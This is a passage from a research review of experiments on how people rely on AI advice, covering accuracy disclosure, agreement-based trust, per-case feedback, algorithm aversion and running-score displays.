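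Bhattacharya and colleagues also conclude that disclosure protected people from the weakest AI. Among participants who weren't told its accuracy, their own accuracy fell by five percentage points between their first and final answers, while the accuracy of those who were told didn't fall. But the two groups finished at almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%. They differed mainly in their first answers, which happened to be better in the group that wasn't told. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for the AI that was right on two of five transcripts, where participants who knew its accuracy finished six points higher than those who didn't.

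The weakest AI was right on one transcript in five, which is worse than guessing at random among the three contestants, since a guess is right a third of the time. Participants who knew its accuracy still switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts.

Expectations may also explain why He and colleagues found no effect of disclosure. In their main study, 281 people decided whether to approve loans, first alone and then with AI advice. One group got no accuracy figure, a second saw a figure of 75%, and a third saw the same figure with an analogy. This compared the AI's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, or to the punctuality of French trains. The AI was right on seven of the ten loans.

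Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed any measure of reliance. Participants' final accuracy was 54% without a figure, 55% with one and 48% with an analogy. The drop in the analogy group was significant, and the researchers suggest that the analogies reminded people that the AI could fail. One participant who saw the weather analogy usually distrusted forecasts and so distrusted the AI. In a second study, 248 people saw all three analogies, and their reliance didn't differ between analogies, even though few of them knew much about French trains, which one analogy used.

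He and colleagues wondered whether people ignore accuracy figures because they don't understand percentages. Their results suggest otherwise, since participants who were more comfortable with numbers did not respond to the analogies differently. They think it more likely that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got only 43% of the loans right. They didn't ask participants how well they thought they were doing, so this explanation remains a guess.

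A simpler possibility is that 75% was close to what people already assumed. Yin and colleagues also found that disclosing an accuracy of 70% produced about the same reliance as giving no figure. A null result at one mid-range figure is therefore poor evidence that disclosure doesn't matter. The experimenter needs to know what accuracy participants would have assumed, or to test a much higher or lower figure.

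### Accuracy figures alongside confidence scores

Many AI systems can report their confidence in each prediction, which might make an overall accuracy figure redundant. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested this with 1,224 people and the speed-dating task. They varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%), the AI's accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%) and its confidence scores, which were between 0.5 and 0.8 for some participants and between 0.8 and 1 for others. Participants again received summary feedback halfway through.

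Before the feedback, participants still followed the AI more when its stated accuracy was higher. Among participants whose AI was right on 55% of the cases, those who saw a stated accuracy of 90% had a switch fraction 5.5 percentage points higher than those who saw 60%. Higher confidence scores made participants rate the AI's predictions as more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether participants followed those predictions.

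The next table gives the effects after the feedback, in standard deviations.

| | Higher confidence scores | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

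Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching, although it was based on only 20 cases. Stated accuracy increased switching only if the AI had done well on those cases, which fits the earlier results of Yin and colleagues.

Confidence scores may still be useful, because the experiment did not test whether people use them to pick out doubtful advice. Each participant saw a narrow range of scores, so the experiment compared an AI with generally high scores to one with generally low scores. In three of the four models, the scores were also only weakly related to whether the prediction was right, which gave participants little reason to rely on them. He and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which people switched more often to predictions with high confidence scores.

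Rechkemmer and Yin also used the same model with both stated accuracy figures. They point out that one model can score differently on different test data. But stating such a figure is honest only if the experimenter has run the test it describes.

### Using accuracy figures to choose between AI systems

Participants in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used accuracy figures to choose an AI rather than to judge its advice. The 330 participants worked through 30 cases involving skin images, loans and hotel reviews. For each case, they could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were poor.

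Some participants saw no information about the AIs, while others saw each one labelled as roughly 65% or 90% accurate. A third of the poor AIs carried the higher label, representing systems that do well in tests and then fail in use.

The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid poor AIs. Participants with labels got about 1.2 more answers right per ten cases when three AIs were poor, and about 0.8 more when six were. There was no significant gain with nine poor AIs, where the labels could help little because even picking only among AIs with a high label raised the chance of finding the good one from one in ten to only one in four.

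These results don't carry over directly to advice, because participants who delegated never saw the AI's answer in time to reject it, and everyone got feedback after each case. But the results do show that accuracy figures help people tell good systems from bad ones when choosing between them, which the single-AI experiments could not test. An AI's overall accuracy figure can't help people tell which of its advice is good.

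Participants still underrelied on AI when they had better information. A further 30 participants saw a second label, for data quality, which let them identify the one good AI among the ten with certainty. They almost always chose it when they delegated, but they delegated only 58% of their cases. As a result, they gave about five fewer correct answers out of 30 on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but their experiment did not test these against each other.

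## What participants go by without accuracy figures or feedback

Participants who get neither an accuracy figure nor feedback have little except their own answers to judge the AI by, so they tend to trust it if it agrees with them when they feel sure. How much they rely on it then depends partly on which cases they see first.

### Equally accurate AIs that agree with people more or less often

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this in three experiments with the speed-dating task and a two-step design. They first ran a pilot study in which 315 people made predictions and rated their confidence. From the results, they picked 20 cases on which people felt sure and at least 80% gave the same answer. The majority answer was right on only 14 of the 20.

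The first experiment began with these cases, and each of its 301 participants worked with one of three AIs. All three were right on 14 of the 20 cases, but one matched the majority's answer on 40% of the 20, another on 70% and the third on 100%. Lu and Yin lowered agreement without changing accuracy by reversing an AI's predictions in pairs, one on a case most people got right and one on a case most people got wrong.

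| First 20 cases | 40% agreement | 70% agreement | 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and AI both right | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Only the majority right | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 3 | 6 |

All participants then judged the same set of another ten cases, chosen because people tend to feel unsure about them. Everyone saw the same advice, which was right on seven of them. Nobody received feedback at any point.

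Participants relied more on this later advice if the AI had agreed with them more often at the start. The 100% group's agreement fraction was about a third of a standard deviation higher than the 40% group's, and its switch fraction was about half a standard deviation higher. Reliance rose for both right and wrong advice, much as it does when people see a high stated accuracy.

Participants who had agreed with the AI more also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable. But the AI with 100% agreement made all six of the majority's errors, so it could not have corrected any of them. The AI with 40% agreement was right on all six, so its advice could have helped people, but only if they could tell those cases from the six on which it was wrong and they were right.

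Lu and Yin asked participants to guess the AI's accuracy just before the last ten cases, which may have strengthened the effect by prompting them to think about how often the AI had agreed with them.

### How agreement stands in for accuracy

A participant who feels sure of an answer concludes that the AI is good if it gives the same answer. If the AI gives a different one, the participant concludes that it is wrong, and the surer they feel, the more they hold the disagreement against it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

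It often works. Suppose a case has two possible answers, a person is right with probability *a*, the AI is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that they agree is:

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate AI on 62% of cases, and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Judging the AIs by agreement therefore ranks them correctly, but it makes both look less accurate than they are and shrinks the 20-point gap between them to 8 points. On cases where the person feels sure and is right 95% of the time, the agreement rates are 77% and 59%, much closer to the AIs' true accuracy. It therefore makes sense to give more weight to agreement on confident answers, as long as people are right more often when they feel confident.

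The heuristic of judging the AI by whether it agrees with the participant fails when both make the same mistakes. If both take two different men for the same person because each has a beard, the participant counts the agreement as evidence that the AI is accurate, even though its answer is wrong.

Pescetelli and Yeung built shared errors into an experiment in which 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. The program kept the task hard enough that participants were right about 70% of the time. They heard advice from four simulated human advisors. The profiles of two of them are below, scaled here to 100 cases.

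| | Agreeable advisor | Accurate advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the participant is right (70 cases) | 55 | 55 |
| Agrees when the participant is wrong (30 cases) | 25 | 5 |
| Total agreement | 80% | 60% |
| Advisor's accuracy | 60% | 80% |

The two advisors differ only on cases the participant gets wrong, where the agreeable advisor usually repeats the error and the accurate one usually contradicts it. Among the 23 participants who got no per-case feedback, trust ratings rose with how often an advisor agreed with them, regardless of its accuracy. Accurate advisors did have slightly more influence on their answers, but agreement had the larger effect. People usually feel less sure when they are wrong, which may be how these participants detected some of the difference in accuracy.

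### When agreement gives nothing away

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) removed agreement as a clue. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer each time.

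In the first four conversations, the AI advisor always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In both groups, it agreed with two of each participant's first answers and disagreed with two, and participants had felt sure of all four. They therefore couldn't tell by counting agreements whether the advisor was always right or always wrong.

In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the participant's answer. In an experiment with 128 students and no feedback, it persuaded 90% of those it had always advised correctly in earlier conversations and 89% of those it had always misled. The students had felt unsure about this last question. A later experiment ended with a question the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence. Without feedback, the AI still talked 38% of participants out of the right answer after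 four helpful conversations and 48% after four misleading ones, but the difference was not significant.

Participants did respond to the quality of the arguments. In the first four conversations of the later experiment, again without feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. When it stated its answer without reasons, it won no more often with right answers (25%) than with wrong ones (32%). Participants seem to have noticed some bad arguments during these conversations, but this did not make them more cautious on the final question.

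Participants can also judge an AI's quality by its explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, participants said they used logical fallacies in the AI's explanations to judge how far to trust its decision. Adding explanations to advice may therefore change participants' opinion of the AI as well as their understanding of the case.

The results of Jones and colleagues fit the idea that people with no better information judge an AI's record by how often it agrees with them. The results don't prove this, because the researchers held the rate of agreement constant.

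### Learning the AI's score

Once people learn how well the AI has done, early agreement seems to matter much less. In another experiment by Lu and Yin, 466 people judged the same 30 cases. The AI matched the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases and was right on either 50% or 80% of them, and the experiment tested all four combinations. Participants learned the AI's accuracy on those cases before starting the last ten.

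Participants relied more on the AI that had scored 80%, by about 0.4 standard deviations in the agreement fraction and 0.3 in the switch fraction. Early agreement had no significant overall effect on either measure.

Participants still rated the more accurate AI as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more, but they followed its advice slightly less, if anything. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with the AI, and then learned that it was usually right, started to doubt their own ability. The drop was not significant, so this explanation is tentative.

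The experiment is also a weaker test than its size suggests, because its levels of agreement were only 30 percentage points apart. In the first experiment, the significant difference was between groups 60 points apart. A fairer test would use the same levels of agreement throughout and tell randomly chosen participants the score.

### Agreement on cases where people feel unsure

A typical session mixes cases that people feel sure about with cases that they don't. Lu and Yin's third experiment tested whether it matters on which of these cases the AI agrees or disagrees with people. Its 402 participants got no information about the AI's performance. They began with 12 cases, of which the AI got 10 right. It matched the majority on 8 and contradicted it on 4. Some groups saw six of the matches on cases where people felt sure, while others saw them on cases where people felt unsure. The four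 contradictions varied between groups in the same way. The other two matches were the same for everyone.

Confident agreement did not consistently raise reliance, nor did confident disagreement consistently lower it, although the researchers had expected both effects. Confident disagreement lowered reliance by nearly 0.3 standard deviations among people who had agreed with the AI on cases they felt sure about, but made no significant difference among those who had agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about.

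Participants' estimates of accuracy may explain this. Those who had agreed with the AI on uncertain cases gave it a lower accuracy estimate, but they also gave themselves a lower one. Reliance tracked the gap between the two estimates more closely than it tracked the estimate for the AI alone. Lu and Yin warn that people who doubt their own ability may not be alarmed enough when an AI contradicts something they are sure of.

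This experiment provides the least reliable evidence of the three. The groups saw different early cases and differed in how often they agreed with the AI. To even out the agreement rates, Lu and Yin analyzed only the 308 people who had agreed with the AI on at most 8 of the 12 cases. But selecting people by answers they gave after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) also studied agreement on difficult cases and found that it had little effect on reliance. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard. The researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the advice matched each participant's first answer on one, five or nine of those ten. Only some participants learned the outcome of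 each early case.

Among people who did not learn the outcomes, those who had agreed with the AI five times rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had agreed with it once. Confidence was about another 0.17 points higher after nine agreements, though this increase was less certain. Among people who learned the outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

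Reliance changed less clearly. When participants were not shown outcomes, the switch fraction on later cases was about 9 percentage points higher after five agreements than after one, but the difference was not quite significant, and nine agreements brought no clear further rise. Participants had been told that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, so they had less need than Lu and Yin's participants to judge the AI by how often it agreed with them. The 493 participants were also split into 18 groups of about 27, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

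A single agreement from the AI can also raise confidence. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, agreement raised participants' confidence by 0.96 scale points, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09.

People who feel surer of themselves may then follow the AI less. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers sometimes differed from the AI's, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. Frequent agreement could therefore make people trust the AI more but feel they need it less, which might explain why Fogliato and colleagues found a clearer effect on confidence than on reliance.

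### People who overrate their own skill

If people judge the AI by comparing it with themselves, those who overrate their own skill should follow its advice less. *Knowing About Knowing* tested this with 249 people who answered logic questions in a two-step design. The AI was right on four of the first six questions, and participants then estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| | Guessed too low | Guessed correctly | Guessed too high |
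|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

The 101 people who overrated themselves rejected far more correct advice than the others did when their own answer was wrong. They were no better at resisting wrong advice, so their overconfidence led to underreliance without reducing overreliance.

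It is uncertain whether overrating their skill made participants rely less on the advice or relying less made them count as overrating it, because they rated answers they had given after seeing the advice. Suppose two people start with two right answers out of six and both expect to finish with four. One accepts two correct recommendations, finishes with four and counts as accurate. The other rejects them, finishes with two and counts as overrating their skill. Only their reliance put them in different groups. Asking people to estimate their score on a block of cases without AI would avoid this problem.

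The researchers also gave some participants a tutorial that revealed their mistakes on four further questions. The tutorial made self-ratings more accurate, but people who had overrated themselves improved from 46% to 51% on the next six questions, a gain that was not significant. Those who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. Part of both changes may be chance, since people with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to average the next time.

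### Early cases as a treatment

When participants get no accuracy figures or feedback, the choice and order of the early cases is an experimental treatment, because it can change how much they rely on the AI. Participants who start with easy cases, chosen to help them settle in, will usually agree confidently with the AI several times in a row, and may then be inclined to follow it on the hard cases. Starting with cases on which the AI makes obvious errors could make them less inclined to follow it. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately opened their mammogram study with correct suggestions.

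Different people can also get different impressions of the same AI. By the formula above, an AI that is right 80% of the time agrees on 74% of cases with an expert who is right 90% of the time, but on only 56% with a novice who is right 60% of the time. The expert therefore has more reason to think well of it. If the two rely on it differently, a researcher could mistake an effect of agreement for an effect of professional training.

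Randomizing the order of cases separately for each participant prevents any one opening sequence from shaping the whole result. Agreement with the AI still influences reliance, so the researcher should also record how often each person's initial answers on the early cases matched the AI's, preferably with a confidence rating for each answer. Skilled people agree more often with a good AI, so a test of whether early agreement predicts later reliance should compare people of similar skill.

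In studies with concurrent advice, researchers can use a pilot group working without AI to learn which cases people feel sure about and how often their answers match the AI's. This also helps when a study compares two AIs, because two equally accurate AIs can differ in how often they agree with participants.

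## Giving feedback after each case

Participants who learn the right answer after each case come to rely more on a good AI and less on a bad one. Their decisions don't always improve, though, and in one task this feedback removed nearly all the benefit of the AI's advice.

People who get summary feedback, such as the scores that Yin and colleagues gave participants halfway through, learn how often the AI was wrong but not on which cases. They need feedback after each case to look for a pattern in its errors.

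### What participants can learn from an outcome

Suppose the AI says that two photographs show the same man, the participant agrees, and a message then reveals that they are different men. The participant could learn several things from this message:

- how accurate the AI is overall
- when it errs, for example on men with similar beards
- how accurate they are themselves
- how to do the task, for example by comparing ears instead of beards

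Feedback that teaches people that the AI is accurate, or that their own answers are poor, gives them a reason to accept more advice, including wrong advice. Learning which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong is the most direct way to reduce overreliance, because it gives people a reason to reject particular recommendations, but it is also the hardest lesson to learn. The AI in the face-matching experiments was wrong on only 3 of every 40 pairs, so feedback would have given participants three examples from which to work out what its errors had in common.

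Comparing a group that gets feedback with one that doesn't measures the combined effect of all four lessons, and few experiments separate the four.

### Risk estimates that got worse with feedback

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested feedback alongside several other ways of presenting advice. Online, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases and answered in steps of 10 points, from 0% to 100%. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions:

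- no AI
- plain advice, with the AI's estimate shown next to the case
- a pre-filled answer, set to the AI's estimate, which participants could change
- a two-step design
- plain advice with an explanation of which details had raised or lowered the estimate
- plain advice with per-case feedback, which revealed what the defendant or borrower had actually done

Each estimate earned a score of 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the defendant keeps to the terms of release and 0.51 if not. Green and Chen then expressed each condition's average score as a gain:

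gain = (score in this condition − score without AI) ÷ (AI's own score − score without AI)

A gain of 0 means participants did no better than people without AI, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the AI alone.

| Gain | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.464 | 0.682 |
| Two-step design | 0.603 | 0.821 |
| Plain advice with per-case feedback | 0.011 | 0.327 |

In both tasks, the two-step design did significantly better than plain advice, and feedback did significantly worse. Pre-filled answers and explanations made no significant difference.

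The differences look large when expressed as gains because the AI was only slightly better than people without it. In the pretrial task, the AI scored 0.803 and people without it scored 0.750, so the gain scale from 0 to 1 covers about 0.05 points. Feedback lowered the average score from 0.774 to 0.751.

### Why yes-or-no outcomes led to extreme estimates

Participants changed their behavior after seeing a single outcome. In the pretrial task, 42.9% of the feedback group's first estimates exactly matched the AI's, compared with an average of 26.4% over the next 39 cases. After the first case, estimates of 0% became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial task and 2.8 times as common in the loan task. Green and Chen conclude that many participants noticed that every outcome was a yes or a no and began to give yes-or-no answers themselves.

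Feedback after each case can tempt participants to make their estimates too extreme, because a more extreme estimate would usually have scored better on the case they just saw. For example, if defendants each have a 30% chance of breaking the terms of release, about seven in ten will comply. In those cases, an estimate of 0% scores a perfect 1 and an estimate of 30% scores 0.91. In the other three, the scores are 0 and 0.51. The average is 0.70 for the 0% estimate and 0.79 for the 30% estimate, so the more extreme estimate does worse in the long run.

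This distortion can't occur in the same form with yes-or-no answers, because participants have no probability to exaggerate. Feedback could still mislead them when outcomes depend partly on luck. If 30% of borrowers with a certain profile default, the best answer for each of them is "will repay", but participants will be told that answer was wrong three times in ten. They may then start rejecting good advice in the hope of catching the exceptions. Feedback is more informative in a task such as face matching, where an error means someone misread the photographs. Green and Chen tested only probability estimates, so their result is weak evidence against feedback in that kind of task.

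Feedback also widened a racial gap. Relative to the AI's estimates, participants given plain advice rated Black defendants an average of 2.3 percentage points riskier than white defendants. The gap was 4.1 points with feedback and 0.6 points in the two-step design.

### First answers that improved without feedback

Participants in the two-step design never learned any outcomes, yet their first answers were better than the answers of people without AI.

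| Average score | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Two-step design, first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Two-step design, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |

Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice on a case, already showed roughly 70% of the improvement over people without AI in the pretrial task and 75% in the loan task. Green and Chen suggest that the AI's estimates on earlier cases had trained the participants. First answers improved over the session in the pretrial task and improved sharply after the first case in the loan task.

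Participants may have learned more from the AI's estimates than from the outcomes because the estimates showed them what a realistic risk looks like. They needed to learn little else. About 32% of the defendants and 26% of the borrowers in the experiment had a bad outcome, so someone who answered 30% on every case without reading any of them would have scored about 0.78 in the pretrial task and 0.81 in the loan task, slightly better than participants with plain advice. Part of the two-step design's benefit may therefore come from teaching people to avoid extreme estimates, and the benefit might be smaller in a task with yes-or-no answers.

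### Speed-dating predictions with feedback

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) found that feedback increased reliance. They ran the same experiment with 800 people from one recruitment site and 711 from another. Participants used a slider to estimate the chance that two people who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, then went through them again with the AI's estimates and could revise their answers. The first two couples were for practice.

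After each revised answer, half of the groups learned whether the couple had gone on a second date. The researchers also varied the explanations. Some groups saw which details affected the AI's advice most in general, some saw which affected it most for that couple, and some saw neither.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects that were not reliable. Feedback also reduced participants' errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction was not significant. Explanations did not significantly reduce errors in either experiment.

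Ahn and colleagues tried to explain why reliance had risen more than accuracy. Participants who received feedback more often moved their estimates past the AI's (21.3% of cases, versus 8.5% without feedback) or away from it (6.6% versus 3.2%). The feedback group had more very small errors but also more very large ones.

In a further exploratory analysis, people with feedback gave less weight to the advice on the next case if following it had just made their answer worse. People without feedback showed no such drop, as they could not know that the advice had hurt them. Giving the advice less weight after an error makes little sense when the error is mostly bad luck, because such an error barely helps predict how good the advice will be on the next case.

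### How the two experiments fit together

The same behavior could have reduced exact matches with the AI in one experiment and raised the weight of advice in the other. Suppose a participant's first answer is 40%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the participant has learned from earlier outcomes to answer 0% or 100%. If they choose 100%, Green and Chen would count the answer as a departure from the advice because it doesn't match the AI's. The weight of advice, however, is (100 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 3, compared with 1 for adopting the AI's estimate exactly. If they choose 0%, the weight is −2. Because participants moved past the AI's estimate much more often than they moved away from it, extreme answers could have raised the average weight.

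The way accuracy was measured may also explain part of the difference. Ahn and colleagues mainly used absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the outcome. For an event with a 30% chance, an estimate of 30% has an average absolute error of 0.42, while an estimate of 0% has an average of 0.30. Absolute error therefore favors the extreme estimate, whereas squared error penalizes it. They also ran checks with squared error, so the measure is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

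Other differences between the experiments could matter too:

- The speed-dating participants had recorded all their first answers before they saw any outcomes. Those in the bail and loan tasks saw the advice with the case and never gave a first answer.
- The speed-dating AI was right about 79% of the time on a balanced set of couples, while the bail AI was only moderately good at telling risky defendants from safe ones.
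- The speed-dating task had ten scored cases instead of 40.

A researcher could test the explanation about extreme answers by running one task in two versions, with participants answering either yes or no or with a probability. If the explanation is correct, feedback should do more harm in the probability version.

### Feedback and the acceptance of wrong advice

Neither experiment reports how often people accepted a wrong yes-or-no recommendation. Jones and colleagues measured this in their experiment where a chatbot with a perfect or very poor record argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. They randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and either to discuss questions with the AI or to see only a one-line hint from it. The table shows how often the students who discussed questions with the AI gave up their correct answer.

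| | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Per-case feedback | 67% | 21% |

With feedback, students accepted the AI's final wrong advice much less often if its earlier advice had always been wrong than if it had always been right. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. The pattern was similar but weaker with one-line hints. With feedback, 25% of students switched when the AI's record was good and 6% when it was bad.

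Feedback reduced students' overreliance on an AI with a bad record, but students with feedback and a reliable AI had the highest rate of overreliance in the table. They had learned that the AI was usually right, but could not have learned from those four conversations when it would be wrong. An experiment with a mostly accurate AI could therefore find that feedback increases overreliance, even though participants have drawn a sensible conclusion.

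The experiment also partly separates the effect of learning about the AI from the effect of learning about oneself. All the students had first answered two of the first four questions wrong, so the difference between 67% and 21% comes from the AI's record rather than their own. But feedback also revealed those two mistakes, and people may be easier to persuade after discovering that they were confidently wrong. This could explain part of the difference between 38% and 67%.

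In an earlier experiment, students who felt unsure about the last question were often persuaded by an AI even after feedback showed that it had been wrong four times in a row. That AI still persuaded 61% of them, compared with 80% for an AI that had been right half the time and 95% for one with a perfect record.

### How quickly people update their view of the AI

People often report no change in how accurate they expect an AI to be after learning whether it was right in a single case. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed data from 240 people who each completed 30 cases involving grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change.

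To judge whether this is too little learning, the researchers compared the estimates with a statistical benchmark. It treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases, *S*. If the person starts with an estimate *p* and then sees *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the new estimate should be:

(*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*)

With a starting estimate of 70% and *S* = 10, one right answer should raise the estimate to about 73%, and one wrong answer should lower it to about 64%. On average, participants moved their estimates about half as far as the benchmark. When they did change an estimate, they moved it about as far as the benchmark, and they were more likely to change it after a surprising outcome.

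Biswas and colleagues warn that people may have learned something even if their estimates stay the same. For example, a person who rounds to the nearest ten would report both 70% and 73% as 70%. Experimenters who ask for such estimates after every case may therefore underestimate learning, and should also check whether people change how often they use the AI.

With enough cases, people can learn when to believe the AI, as well as how accurate it is overall. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw the AI's confidence scores and got better over successive trials at telling when it was right. They improved most when the researchers had reversed the scores, so that high confidence went with errors. The scores gave participants a visible cue to learn from in every case, and many AI systems don't provide one.

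### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Feedback can also lead people to reject an AI that performs better than they do. This is the best-known result of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people forecast how successful business school students had been, as a percentile of their class. Before the ten forecasts that counted toward pay, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Others saw a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, a third group did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

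Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four studies that varied whether people saw those results. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human. Even they chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies. Seeing the human forecaster's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

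Some groups saw only their own results and others only the model's, so the design separates learning about the model from learning about oneself better than most designs do. Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's.

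Dietvorst and colleagues had participants make a single choice between the model and a human forecaster. This does not measure reliance on advice, because participants could not accept one forecast and reject the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Participants in AI-advice experiments always have at least that much control.

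The answer format may also have contributed. A percentile forecast is almost never exactly right, so people who saw the model's results in the first study saw an error nearly every time, even though the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and participants missed by 27. When an AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80% of cases, people who get feedback mostly see correct answers, which may be why feedback often raises reliance on such an AI.

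Later work has narrowed the claim that people avoid algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people can prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, and noted that earlier evidence of aversion came from people who had seen the algorithm err. Across seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced the aversion to a belief that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. They proposed telling users when an algorithm does learn.

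*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), followed people over ten rounds. In each round, participants forecast river levels to decide how high to stack sandbags, saw a forecast labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human expert, revised their own forecast, and learned the true level. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but all the later advice was good.

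The experiment showed no sign that participants reduced their use of the algorithm's advice more than the expert's right after the error, and use of the algorithm's advice then grew faster than use of the expert's. With only 87 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The screen also showed the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, which would have helped participants see the bad forecast as an exception.

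More recent results with chatbots don't show aversion either. In another experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisors persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

### Displaying a running score

A running score of the AI's results could help people avoid overreacting to single errors. One bad outcome changes a total over 30 cases only slightly, and users can compare the AI's total with their own to see which is higher.

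*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated bakery. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose how many loaves to order without knowing the demand, saw the AI's recommendation, and then kept their own number or took the AI's. One group also saw the AI's total profit so far next to their own.

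The running-score display raised trust in the AI but did not significantly change how often participants followed it. Those who had the display took the AI's recommendation in 48.2% of rounds, compared with 45.2% for those who saw only the recommendation and some general information about the AI. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed the AI, so they left a lot of good advice unused even when they could see the profit gap. Altintas and colleagues recruited the running-score group in September 2022, four months after the others, so differences between the two sets of recruits could have hidden an effect on reliance or contributed to the one on trust.

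Like a stated accuracy, a running score gives no help with individual recommendations, but people can watch it build up from their own cases.

### The case for and against giving feedback

The main argument for leaving feedback out is that many workers never get it, or get it too late to learn from it. Green and Chen acknowledge that judges and lenders would not learn outcomes immediately. They could provide an outcome for every case only because their experiment included only defendants whom courts had released and loans that a company had granted, whereas in practice nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

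Even when an outcome arrives, it may not show whether the advice was good. As Jones and colleagues point out, a job application can fail for many reasons unrelated to the AI's help, and some historical or political questions never get a decisive answer. Participants who receive clear, immediate feedback in an experiment may learn to resist a bad AI's advice, while people who use the same AI at work keep trusting it. An experimenter who includes feedback could then underestimate overreliance in the workplace.

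The argument for giving feedback is that, without it, participants have little chance of discovering that an AI is unreliable and may judge it by how often it agrees with them, as Lu and Yin found. An experiment without feedback therefore can't show how experienced users behave when their work reveals the AI's errors. Ahn and colleagues give the example of voice assistants, whose users can often tell at once that the device has misunderstood them.

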